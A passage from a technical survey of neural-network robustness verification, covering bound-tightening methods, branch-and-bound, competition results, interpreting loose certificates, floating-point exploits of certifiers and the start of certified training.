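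Their fast method, FastC2V, first runs ordinary backsubstitution with DeepPoly's lines. It then finds an input where the resulting bound is lowest and computes the output that the relaxation assigns to each neuron there. If that output violates any of the new inequalities, the most violated one replaces the neuron's upper line, and the backward pass runs again. In the worked example, the ordinary bound is 0.5 − x₁, which is lowest at x₁ = 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the upper lines give h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, but the inequalities h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ limit both to 1. After these inequalities replace the upper lines, the next pass returns a bound of 0.5.

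A slower method, OptC2V, adds violated inequalities to the linear program over the triangles in three rounds. kPoly bounds several neurons together. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, with the average time per image in brackets. The two fully connected networks had no adversarial training. The MNIST convolutional network was trained with DiffAI, an early certified-training method, and the CIFAR-10 network with PGD examples.

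| Method | MNIST, 6×100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST, 9×200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST, convolutional, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 691 (16.3 s) | 390 (15.3 s) |
| Linear program over triangles | 201 (50.5 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (24.9 s) | 373 (38.1 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (136.7 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102.0 s) | 398 (104.8 s) |
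| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| Attack's limit | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

On the 9×200 network, FastC2V verified 85 more images than the linear program in about a fiftieth of the time. It beat the linear program on six of the seven networks tested, all except the one trained with DiffAI. One well-chosen inequality per neuron thus often works better than the full triangle relaxation. The times come from sequential code on a CPU, so only their ratios are of much use today.

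On the 6×100 network, even OptC2V verified only about half of the images that might be robust. On the network trained with DiffAI, it verified 771 of the 831 images that might be robust, although the perturbation size ε was more than ten times as large.

### Several neurons together

A verifier can also write inequalities that link the outputs of several neurons. The worked example needs just one:

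h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

As before, h₁ + h₂ equals (z₁ + z₂)/2 plus half of |z₁| + |z₂|. Here |z₁| + |z₂| equals the larger of |z₁ + z₂| = 2|x₁| and |z₁ − z₂| = 2|x₂|, so it is at most 2. Since (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁, the margin is at least 2.5 − 1 − x₁, which is never below 0.5. Adding the two triangle lines gives the same inequality with 2 in place of 1, so the triangle bound is looser by exactly 1.

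The improvement depends on having limits on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. With only the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂, the verifier would have to allow for z₁ = z₂ = 2, where h₁ + h₂ is 4 and the joint inequality fails. The smallest convex set for the pair would then be the one given by applying each neuron's triangle separately, so treating the neurons jointly would add nothing. Multi-neuron methods therefore have to bound combinations of neuron inputs first, which takes extra computation.

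kPoly computes joint relaxations for small groups of neurons in the same layer. A group of k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ sign patterns, so the groups have to stay small, and there are many possible groups to choose from. PRIMA, a later method, approximates the convex set of each group instead of computing it exactly, which makes larger numbers of groups affordable.

On the 6×100 network, kPoly verified more than twice as many images as the linear program over triangles. kPoly's developers reported average times between 40 seconds and 8 minutes per image, on different hardware. kPoly verified more images than OptC2V on two of the seven networks and fewer on the other five. Unlike OptC2V, kPoly uses correlations between neurons in a layer. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

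### Semidefinite bounds

The semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. Only the last condition is nonlinear, because it multiplies variables. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. A matrix of true products has rank 1 and no negative eigenvalues. To make the problem convex, the relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the eigenvalue condition.

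The matrix can hold products of different neurons, so the bound accounts for how they vary together. But the matrix has n² entries for n neurons, and the solving time grows roughly with n³, so doubling the number of neurons makes solving take about eight times as long. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

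SDP-CROWN avoids the large matrix. It can take the slopes from ordinary bound propagation and use semidefinite programming only to derive a better constant term, which needs one extra parameter λ per layer. In the worked example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) all lie within distance 2 of the origin. Over the square around this disc, the triangle lines give

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2.

For the disc itself, SDP-CROWN replaces the 2 with 2λ + 1/(4λ), which is valid for any positive λ. This expression is smallest at λ = 1/(2√2), where it equals √2, so the margin is at least 2.5 − √2 − 1, or about 0.09. Affine-image propagation gave the same value. The constant is smaller by a factor of √2 in two dimensions, and Chiu and colleagues prove that in n dimensions the bound can be tighter by a factor of up to √n.

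SDP-CROWN was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, which is too large for traditional semidefinite methods. The allowed inputs formed a Euclidean ball. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, β-CROWN 5%, and BICCOS, which combines branch-and-bound with cutting planes, 6%.

These differences mostly reflect how poorly a box fits a ball. The same experiment included a simple baseline that multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances. This baseline verified 47.5% of the images in almost no time. SDP-CROWN's gain over the best fast method was therefore 16 percentage points, not 61. The experiment does not show how much SDP-CROWN would add when the input set is a box.

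### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound usually splits a case in two by fixing the sign of one unstable neuron's input. The ReLU is then zero in one case and the identity in the other, so neither case needs a relaxation for that neuron. The property is proved once every remaining case has a positive bound.

The worked example takes two splits. The first is on z₁, and only the half where z₁ is positive needs the second, on z₂.

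| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − z₂/2 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The three cases that were not split further (the leaves of the search tree) cover the whole box, and each has a bound of 0.5. The proof took five bound computations instead of one.

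Replacing the ReLU was enough here, but a split also restricts the inputs, and a bound that ignores the restriction can be too low. β-CROWN accounts for the restriction without solving a linear program. On a branch where z ≤ 0, the term βz is never positive for β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on m + βz is also a lower bound on m. For example, the smallest value of −x₁ − x₂ on the branch x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is 0. Minimising over the whole box gives −2, but adding β(x₁ + x₂) with β = 1 cancels both terms and gives 0. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes α by gradient steps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this involves only matrix operations, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once.

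For networks with few inputs, such as controllers, verifiers often split the input box instead of the neurons. Either way, each extra level of splitting can double the number of cases. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 across five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

Much of this work goes into bounds near the top of the tree that turn out to be negative. The bound usually rises with every split along a path down the tree. It never fell on 72% of the paths for one MNIST network, and on more than 97% for each of the other four. The exceptions occur because α-CROWN optimises its slopes afresh at every node, so the new relaxation need not lie inside the old one. Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, tries to skip the negative bounds by splitting several neurons at once and then searching for the point on the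 path where the bound turns positive. On 500 problems, it reduced average verification time by 17–30% compared with two existing tools. That saving is useful, but it hardly changes which problems can be solved if the tree doubles with every level.

### Cutting planes and clipping

Tightening the bounds inside the tree is a better way to control its size. A cutting plane, such as the joint inequality for h₁ and h₂, is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample.

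GCP-CROWN can take such inequalities from a mixed-integer solver and include them in bound propagation. BICCOS derives them from the search tree. If it has proved the case where z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, any counterexample must have a different combination of signs. This can be written as s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0, where sᵢ is 1 when zᵢ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The inequality also holds in the rest of the tree, so one finished case can help prove others.

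*Clip-and-Verify* tightens the intermediate bounds inside the tree. The version of clipping shown earlier, which shrinks the input box, takes very little computation. In one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, updating the intermediate bounds this way took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for new backward passes.

Shrinking the box doesn't help on a branch with a diagonal constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, where both inputs can still take every value in [−1, 1]. But the constraint does lower the maximum of a neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂ from 3 to 1. A second version, complete clipping, finds this tighter bound by optimising each neuron's bound subject to the constraint. With a single constraint, it finds the best value for one multiplier by sorting a list of candidates. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds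 on a GPU, while a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

The next table shows the share of instances each method proved and its average time. The first two rows are adversarially trained networks, and the others are benchmarks from the verification competition.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
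|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN, ε = 0.3 | 71.0% (4.3 s) | 71.5% (6.6 s) | 76.0% (6.9 s) | 76.0% (6.4 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN, ε = 2/255 | 47.0% (8.3 s) | 49.5% (12.2 s) | 51.0% (10.8 s) | 51.5% (7.7 s) | 65.0% |
| oval22 | 66.7% (29.4 s) | 83.3% (63.5 s) | 83.3% (31.7 s) | 90.0% (46.5 s) | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 59.5% (8.2 s) | not reported | 60.5% (8.8 s) | 65.5% (8.2 s) | 84.0% |
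| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 67.5% (8.7 s) | not reported | 69.0% (9.7 s) | 72.0% (10.5 s) | 78.5% |

On the MNIST network, cutting planes close almost the entire gap, leaving at most one image in 200 undecided. On the CIFAR-10 network, cuts and clipping together add 4.5 percentage points to β-CROWN, but the best result is still 13.5 points below the upper limit. Some of the images in that gap may have adversarial examples that nobody has found.

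The times are averages over proved instances only, so a method that proves more of the difficult instances may look slower. This probably explains why clipping appears to slow BICCOS down on oval22, where BICCOS with clipping proved two more of the 30 instances.

Tighter bounds do not always save time. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, complete clipping needed 1.5 million subproblems, compared with 3.1 million for shrinking the box, but it was 11% slower because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, a benchmark from database and computer systems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by a fifth but took 2.4 times as long. Neither version of clipping changed the number of properties proved by more than one on either benchmark.

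The results were very different on the hardest control problems, such as certifying that a controller keeps a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor stable over a large region of states. α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. It finished in 58 hours when the box was shrunk, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, which involved 1.1 billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. In a search this large, modestly tightening every bound removes whole branches of the tree, which saves far more time than the tightening adds.

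### Competition results

The annual competition gives the broadest picture of what verifiers can do. The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks and seven tools in the final ranking. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Each benchmark had its own time limits, which could total at most six hours. The limit was 20 seconds per property for small text classifiers, 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, and up to 480 seconds for traffic-sign recognition. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

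The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network nearly constant. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons and five inputs, but its properties cover large regions of the input space, and the original verification runs took from seconds to days. The two vision transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers had made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. Clipping raised the share of properties that β-CROWN proved on these transformers from 59% to 61%, although none of the properties had a known counterexample.

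The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks have 200 instances each, and some remain unsolved. On CIFAR-100, *Clip-and-Verify* reports proofs for 131 of the at most 168 instances that could be true, leaving 37 open. On Tiny ImageNet, it reports 144 of at most 157, leaving 13. The choice of tool matters more than any single refinement. Plain β-CROWN proved 119 of the CIFAR-100 instances in the *Clip-and-Verify* experiments, whereas in the 2024 competition PyRAT proved 68 and Marabou, another established verifier, proved none.

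These percentages do not apply to ordinary test sets. The benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could verify, so the remaining images are harder than average. But its networks were trained using CROWN, which makes them easier to verify than normally trained networks.

Not every entry produced proofs. SobolBox samples the input set and may report that a property holds based on those samples, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes an optional method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* kept the common file formats and the rented Amazon machines, and tool developers again supplied their own parameters.

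### Memory

GPU memory also limits the size of the networks that can be bounded. Standard implementations keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU, and the GPUs available in the 2025 competition had 16 or 24 GB. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights. In an experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, bounding a network with one such layer for a batch of 2,048 inputs took about 27 GB.

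They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over two GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound coefficients, and it halved peak memory, but their implementation had to take some intermediate bounds from IBP. The resulting bounds matched those of ordinary CROWN on the smallest networks, but on a network labelled 256×6 they were looser by as much as 792. A bound that loose is still sound, but it is useless for proving anything.

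The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer's weights just before using them. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide fully connected networks.

That saving disappeared once branch-and-bound began. α-CROWN stores a separate slope for each neuron, each output condition and each subproblem in the batch. In the 256×6 network, the weights take up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so dividing the weights saved no measurable memory, and communication between the GPUs added about 4 MB. Memory use also depends heavily on batch size, rising from 212 MB to 1,537 MB when the batch grew from 512 to 4,096 subproblems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name dividing the slopes between GPUs as the next step, but nobody has yet shown that it would solve the problem. All their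 experiments used two GPUs.

### Time limits

Complete verifiers often spend most of their time on a few difficult images. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) measured how much that time contributes to comparisons of training methods. They trained many networks with each method and used α,β-CROWN to find the ones with the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy, meaning that no other network from the same method was better on one without being worse on the other.

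Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left these sets of best networks unchanged on CIFAR-10. For ε = 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, two training methods that combine IBP bounds with attacks. Kaulen and colleagues describe the general reduction as more than an order of magnitude, but in these two examples it was a factor of about 6 and 7, respectively. Under the 1,000-second limit, roughly 85% of the verification time in these examples was spent on images after their first 100 seconds.

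Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds to give the same result. All of these networks were trained using IBP or CROWN bounds, so most of their robust images are quick to verify. A 100-second limit could be much more misleading for an adversarially trained network, where a verifier may time out on nearly every image.

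## What does a loose certificate tell you?

A positive lower bound on the margin proves that the network is robust on the whole input box, however loose the bound is. If the bound is negative, the network may still be robust, and you need a smaller box, an attack or a tighter method to learn more.

### The certified radius

A bound that is negative at one perturbation radius can be positive at a smaller one. The certified radius is the largest radius up to which a verifier can prove the label safe. The worked example used a box of radius 1. For a general radius ε, the methods give the following bounds on the margin around the origin.

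| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.5 − 4ε | 0.625 |
| Triangle relaxation | 2.5 − 3ε | 0.833 |
| Affine-image propagation | 2.5 − (1 + √2)ε | 1.036 |
| Exact minimum | 2.5 − 2ε | 1.25 |

At ε = 0.6, the IBP bound is 0.1 and the true minimum is 1.3. The bound is loose, but it is above zero, so IBP proves that the label cannot change, just as a complete verifier would. The looseness only matters for ε between 0.625 and 1.25, where the label is safe but IBP cannot prove it.

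If an input has a positive margin, every sound method mentioned so far certifies some radius around it, because the method's bound approaches that margin as the box shrinks to a point. For deeper networks the bound is not a simple function of ε, so verifiers usually find the certified radius by trying different values of ε.

Lipschitz certification finds a radius by dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant L. Between two inputs, the margin changes by at most L times their distance, so if the margin at x₀ is m, no input closer than m/L can have a different label. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes certifiers that compute L from the layers' weight matrices and then check each input in milliseconds. In the worked example, each layer stretches Euclidean distances by at most √2, so L = 2 and the certified distance is 2.5/2 = 1.25,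 which is exact. A box of radius ε reaches √2·ε from its centre, so the same constant certifies boxes up to a radius of 0.884, slightly more than the triangle relaxation does.

### Reading the gap between a bound and an attack

In the worked example at ε = 1, IBP and a perfect attack place the minimum margin between −1.5 and 0.5. The gap is the verifier's looseness plus whatever the attack missed, and you cannot tell from the two bounds alone how much each contributes. Tightening either bound gives a partial answer. For example, the triangle relaxation raises the lower bound to −0.5, so at least half of the original gap was due to IBP.

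The same interpretation applies to test-set accuracy. De Palma compared pairs of networks with the same architecture. The teacher had ordinary adversarial training, and the student had certified training with an added term that pulled its internal features towards the teacher's. The table lists accuracy without an attack, accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks) and certified accuracy. The verifier used branch-and-bound for at most 600 seconds per image.

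| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
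| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |
| | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

In the first pair, the verifier certified 322 of 500 images for the student and 6 for the teacher. The share of images on which the student is actually robust lies between roughly 64% and 71%, while the teacher's share could be anywhere between roughly 1% and 73%, so either network could be the more robust one. The student's advantage is that the verifier can prove its robustness in the time available.

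The certified figures are lower bounds, since a longer time limit or a tighter verifier could only raise them. They also cover only a subset of the test images, which makes some comparisons within a row unreliable. For example, the Tiny ImageNet student's certified accuracy is higher than its accuracy under attack, which would be impossible on the same images because no attack can succeed on an image that a sound verifier has certified. On ImageNet 64×64, the student's 5.6% is well below the 14.12% average of six training runs of the same method in De Palma's main evaluation. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the main evaluation gives 64.43%, almost the same as the figure on the subset.

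### Negative bounds

Moving the centre of the box in the earlier two-neuron network from (0, 0) to (0, d), while keeping the radius at 1, shows how little we can learn from a negative bound. The network classifies all three centres below correctly.

| Centre of the box | IBP bound | Triangle bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

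IBP returns the same bound, −1.5, for all three boxes, although the first is safe and the other two contain adversarial examples. The bound is exact for the third box. So you can't tell from a bound of −1.5 whether a box is safe or how loose the bound is.

When a verifier fails to certify an input on a trained network, the input is often robust but the bound is too loose to prove it. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares three relaxations on a network with one hidden layer at ε = 0.1. The linear program certified 12.31% of inputs, the semidefinite relaxation certified 86.15%, and an intermediate method, which adds a selection of small quadratic constraints to the linear program, certified 52.31%. At least 73.84% of the inputs were therefore robust but not certified by the linear program, which is more than four in five of its failures. On a network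 with two hidden layers, the linear program certified nothing at ε = 0.04, while the intermediate method certified 60% even at ε = 0.10. Chiu and colleagues found a larger gap on an MNIST network, where α-CROWN certified no images and affine-image propagation certified 90.5%.

A weak verifier can still save time when run before a strong one, because the strong verifier can skip any image for which the weak one finds a positive bound. In the same experiment, the semidefinite relaxation took about 329 minutes per image. A staged verifier that starts with the linear program certified the same 86.15% in 168 minutes per image, and starting with the intermediate method reduced this to 92 minutes.

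### Rankings

Researchers also use bounds to compare inputs, regions or networks, even when no bound is positive. In the last table, the triangle bounds rank the three boxes correctly, but the IBP bounds don't distinguish them. A ranking by lower bounds is reliable only if looseness varies less between the items than the bounds do. If A's bound is 1 higher than B's, A has the higher true minimum unless B's bound is at least 1 looser than A's.

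An attack can sometimes settle whether A or B is safer. If A's lower bound is higher than the margin an attack reached on B, A is certainly safer. The equivalent test for networks is whether one network's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. This test is strict, and published improvements often fail it. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma's method raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% compared with the same training without a teacher. But the networks trained without a teacher kept 69.03% accuracy under attack, so they might still be robust on a larger share of inputs. The new method also raised accuracy under attack, to 70.62%, which makes a real improvement likely but does not prove it.

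Which network scores best can also depend on the verifier. De Palma varied the weight of the teacher's term in the loss and measured certified accuracy with branch-and-bound and with the better result of CROWN and IBP. At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy peaked at a lower weight with CROWN and IBP than with branch-and-bound. Choosing the weight with CROWN and IBP to save time would therefore have produced a network with lower certified accuracy under branch-and-bound.

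Loose bounds do less harm when a verifier uses them to choose splits in branch-and-bound. A split is meant only to raise the verifier's own bound and does not change the network's true minimum over the box, so the loose bound is the right quantity to compare. A poor choice wastes time but does not make the proof unsound. However, a split's benefit may appear only after further splits. Suppose a verifier scores each split of the worked example by the worse of the two resulting triangle bounds. Splitting on the sign of z₁ leaves the score at −0.5, so it looks useless, while cutting the box at x₁ = 0 raises the score to −0.17. Yet both choices lead to a complete proof after five bound computations.

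### Bounds as a test of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used tightness to measure how well researchers understand a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs, and measured the length of each proof by counting the arithmetic operations it required.

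Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy. Shorter proofs rely on a pattern found in the weights, that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. One proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, because for this architecture correct answers on those imply correct answers on the rest. Even shorter proofs group many small numbers together and assume the worst case within the group.

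| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Small numbers grouped, without regrouping shared terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The next factor of 16 loses another 25 points. The last two rows differ because the cruder proof ignores the dependence between terms, the same problem that IBP has. To bound f(x, y) + g(y, z) from below, it minimises the two terms separately, so y can take a different value in each. The better proof first averages g over z and moves that average, which depends only on y, into the first term. This doubles the proved accuracy for about the same amount of computation.

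These proofs assume the worst about every part of the network that the explanation leaves out, so a short proof with a high bound is good evidence that the explanation covers what matters. The proof has to be short because trying every input gives the exact answer without any understanding. Gross and colleagues also found that bounds were tighter in networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple form the proofs assumed. The clearest such relationship had an R² of 0.41, so it accounted for less than half of the variation between networks.

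A vacuous bound, one that proves almost nothing, is harder to interpret. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix behind the attention scores, every simplification was accurate. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. The explanation was correct but incomplete, because it left out why the small errors don't add up in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. So far, this evidence comes from one-layer networks on a toy task, and Gross and colleagues say that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

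### Accepting a small chance of error

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, a method that computes tighter bounds that are not certain to hold. It draws random inputs from the box, records the smallest and largest input that each neuron receives, and uses these sampled ranges in place of the intermediate bounds of a method such as CROWN. A sampled range can't be wider than the true range and is usually narrower, so the relaxation lines drawn from it may cut off values that the neuron can reach.

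The weaker of Marzari and colleagues' two guarantees covers only part of the box. With n independent samples, the probability is 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the box gives outputs no lower than the smallest one sampled. For 99% confidence and R = 99.9%, this takes about 4,600 samples. They apply the formula to both ends of the range at once, but the standard result for that requires about 6,600. The larger problem is that an attacker does not pick inputs at random, and all the adversarial examples could lie in the remaining 0.1%.

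The stronger guarantee is meant to cover the whole box. To obtain it, PT-LiRPA widens each sampled range by an amount estimated from the spacing of the most extreme samples, using a statistical method called extreme value theory. On a small network with two inputs, the true output range is [−33.0, 18.89]. CROWN gives [−42, 24.3], and CROWN with the widened sampled ranges gives [−34.91, 24.3], which removes most of the looseness at the lower end. Applying the statistical estimate directly to the output gives [−34.02, 18.83], which misses the true maximum. PT-LiRPA therefore uses linear bounds for the final step.

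On seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with ten images each, the radii PT-LiRPA certified at 99% confidence were 1.6 to 3.6 times those of CROWN, and the sampling took less than a second per network. The two methods rank two of the MNIST ReLU networks in opposite order of robustness. CROWN's average radius is 0.0357 for the two-layer network and 0.0311 for the three-layer one, while PT-LiRPA's are 0.0558 and 0.0665. CROWN may underestimate the deeper network's robustness because its errors accumulate with depth, or PT-LiRPA may overestimate it.

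In high dimensions, random sampling may greatly underestimate the range of a neuron's values. Consider a neuron that adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can shift the sum by up to 784ε, and IBP computes this range exactly. If the perturbation is uniformly random, the sum has a standard deviation of only about 16ε, and even the largest of 350,000 samples, the number used in the experiments, will be near 75ε. The statistical correction averaged about 8% of the sampled value on the MNIST networks, and a correction of that size would still leave the estimated range about ten times too narrow.

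A range that is too narrow does not always make the final bound invalid. Marzari and colleagues compared their output bounds for one image with an exact solver's, and all ten contained the true range. But the 99% figure assumes that the samples already behave as they would near the true extreme, which is doubtful for a box with hundreds of dimensions. Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to formal verifiers on problems the verifiers cannot solve, and its results should be kept separate from proofs.

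### Rounding errors and bugs

Ordinary certificates can fail too, because deployed networks round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found adversarial inputs where a complete verifier had claimed the network was robust. A complete verifier leaves no margin for rounding errors, so a loose certificate might seem safer.

Murray tested this on a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Three image classifiers run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic all had false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally used, such as 0.3 in Euclidean distance for MNIST, a search found no test image with a false certificate. The slack was enough to cover the rounding errors in practice because they were tiny, but the certifier never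 checks that they are.

Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this leaves the network nearly unchanged, and its test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network changed in the same way, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

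The software may also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in how an earlier certifier calculated Lipschitz constants. An attacker who chose a network's initial weights could exploit the bug to get certificates for inputs that were not robust, even if the victim then trained the network for robustness.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, note that few verifiers do this throughout. PyRAT, for example, controls rounding on a CPU but not on a GPU, because the library it uses there has no such option. Outward rounding does not by itself cover a deployed network whose operations may run in a different order, a problem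 that Szász and colleagues exploit.

Murray bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere within the radius, and requires the margin to exceed that amount as well. On dense networks for four image datasets and one tabular dataset, this reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

### Are small boxes worth certifying?

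Even a flawless certificate covers only its input box. At ε = 2/255, each colour value may change by at most two of its 255 steps. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes some values by far more, and so does a sticker on a stop sign. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their concerns include the lack of clear criteria for choosing a certification scheme and the risk that users expect too much from the word "guaranteed".

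When a network is in use, a certificate for an input also applies to whatever label the network assigns, even if that label is wrong. In the worked example, the network assigns the point (2, 0) to the rival class, and IBP certifies that label up to a radius of 0.375. If an attacker had moved the input there from near the origin, the user would see a wrong label with a valid certificate.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that such certificates are a minimal requirement, because a network that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be reliable under larger ones. It also argues that a proof ends the cycle in which better attacks break each new defence. The paper adds that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict in principle, because under mild assumptions about the data, a function exists that is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify.

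The first argument is persuasive if users treat the certificate only as a necessary condition. The existence result is less helpful in practice because it doesn't show how to train such a function. In De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10, the certifiable student's ordinary accuracy was 6.7 percentage points lower than its teacher's at ε = 2/255, and 23 points lower at 8/255. For most users, these additional ordinary errors could easily matter more than the attacks that the certificate rules out.

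Verifiers can handle more than small changes in pixels. The ACAS Xu properties cover regions of aircraft positions and speeds, and Tsao and Talbot mention image rotations as another possible specification. Marzari and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for brightness distortions that vary smoothly across a CIFAR-10 image. An extra layer in front of the network generates the distorted image from 16 parameters, so the input box limits those parameters instead of thousands of pixel values.

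## How does a bound work as a training loss?

Certified training keeps the bounding method fixed and changes the network's weights until the bound proves the network robust on the training inputs, whereas verification looks for a better bound on a fixed network. The training bound must take little compute, because it is computed for every image in every batch, and it must change smoothly with the weights so that gradient descent can improve it.

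### The certified loss

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the margins. If m₁, m₂, … are the margins of the correct class over each rival, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Raising any margin lowers this loss, so replacing a margin with something smaller can only increase it. Let L₁, L₂, … be a verifier's lower bounds on the margins over the input box. Then

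ln(1 + e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) + …)

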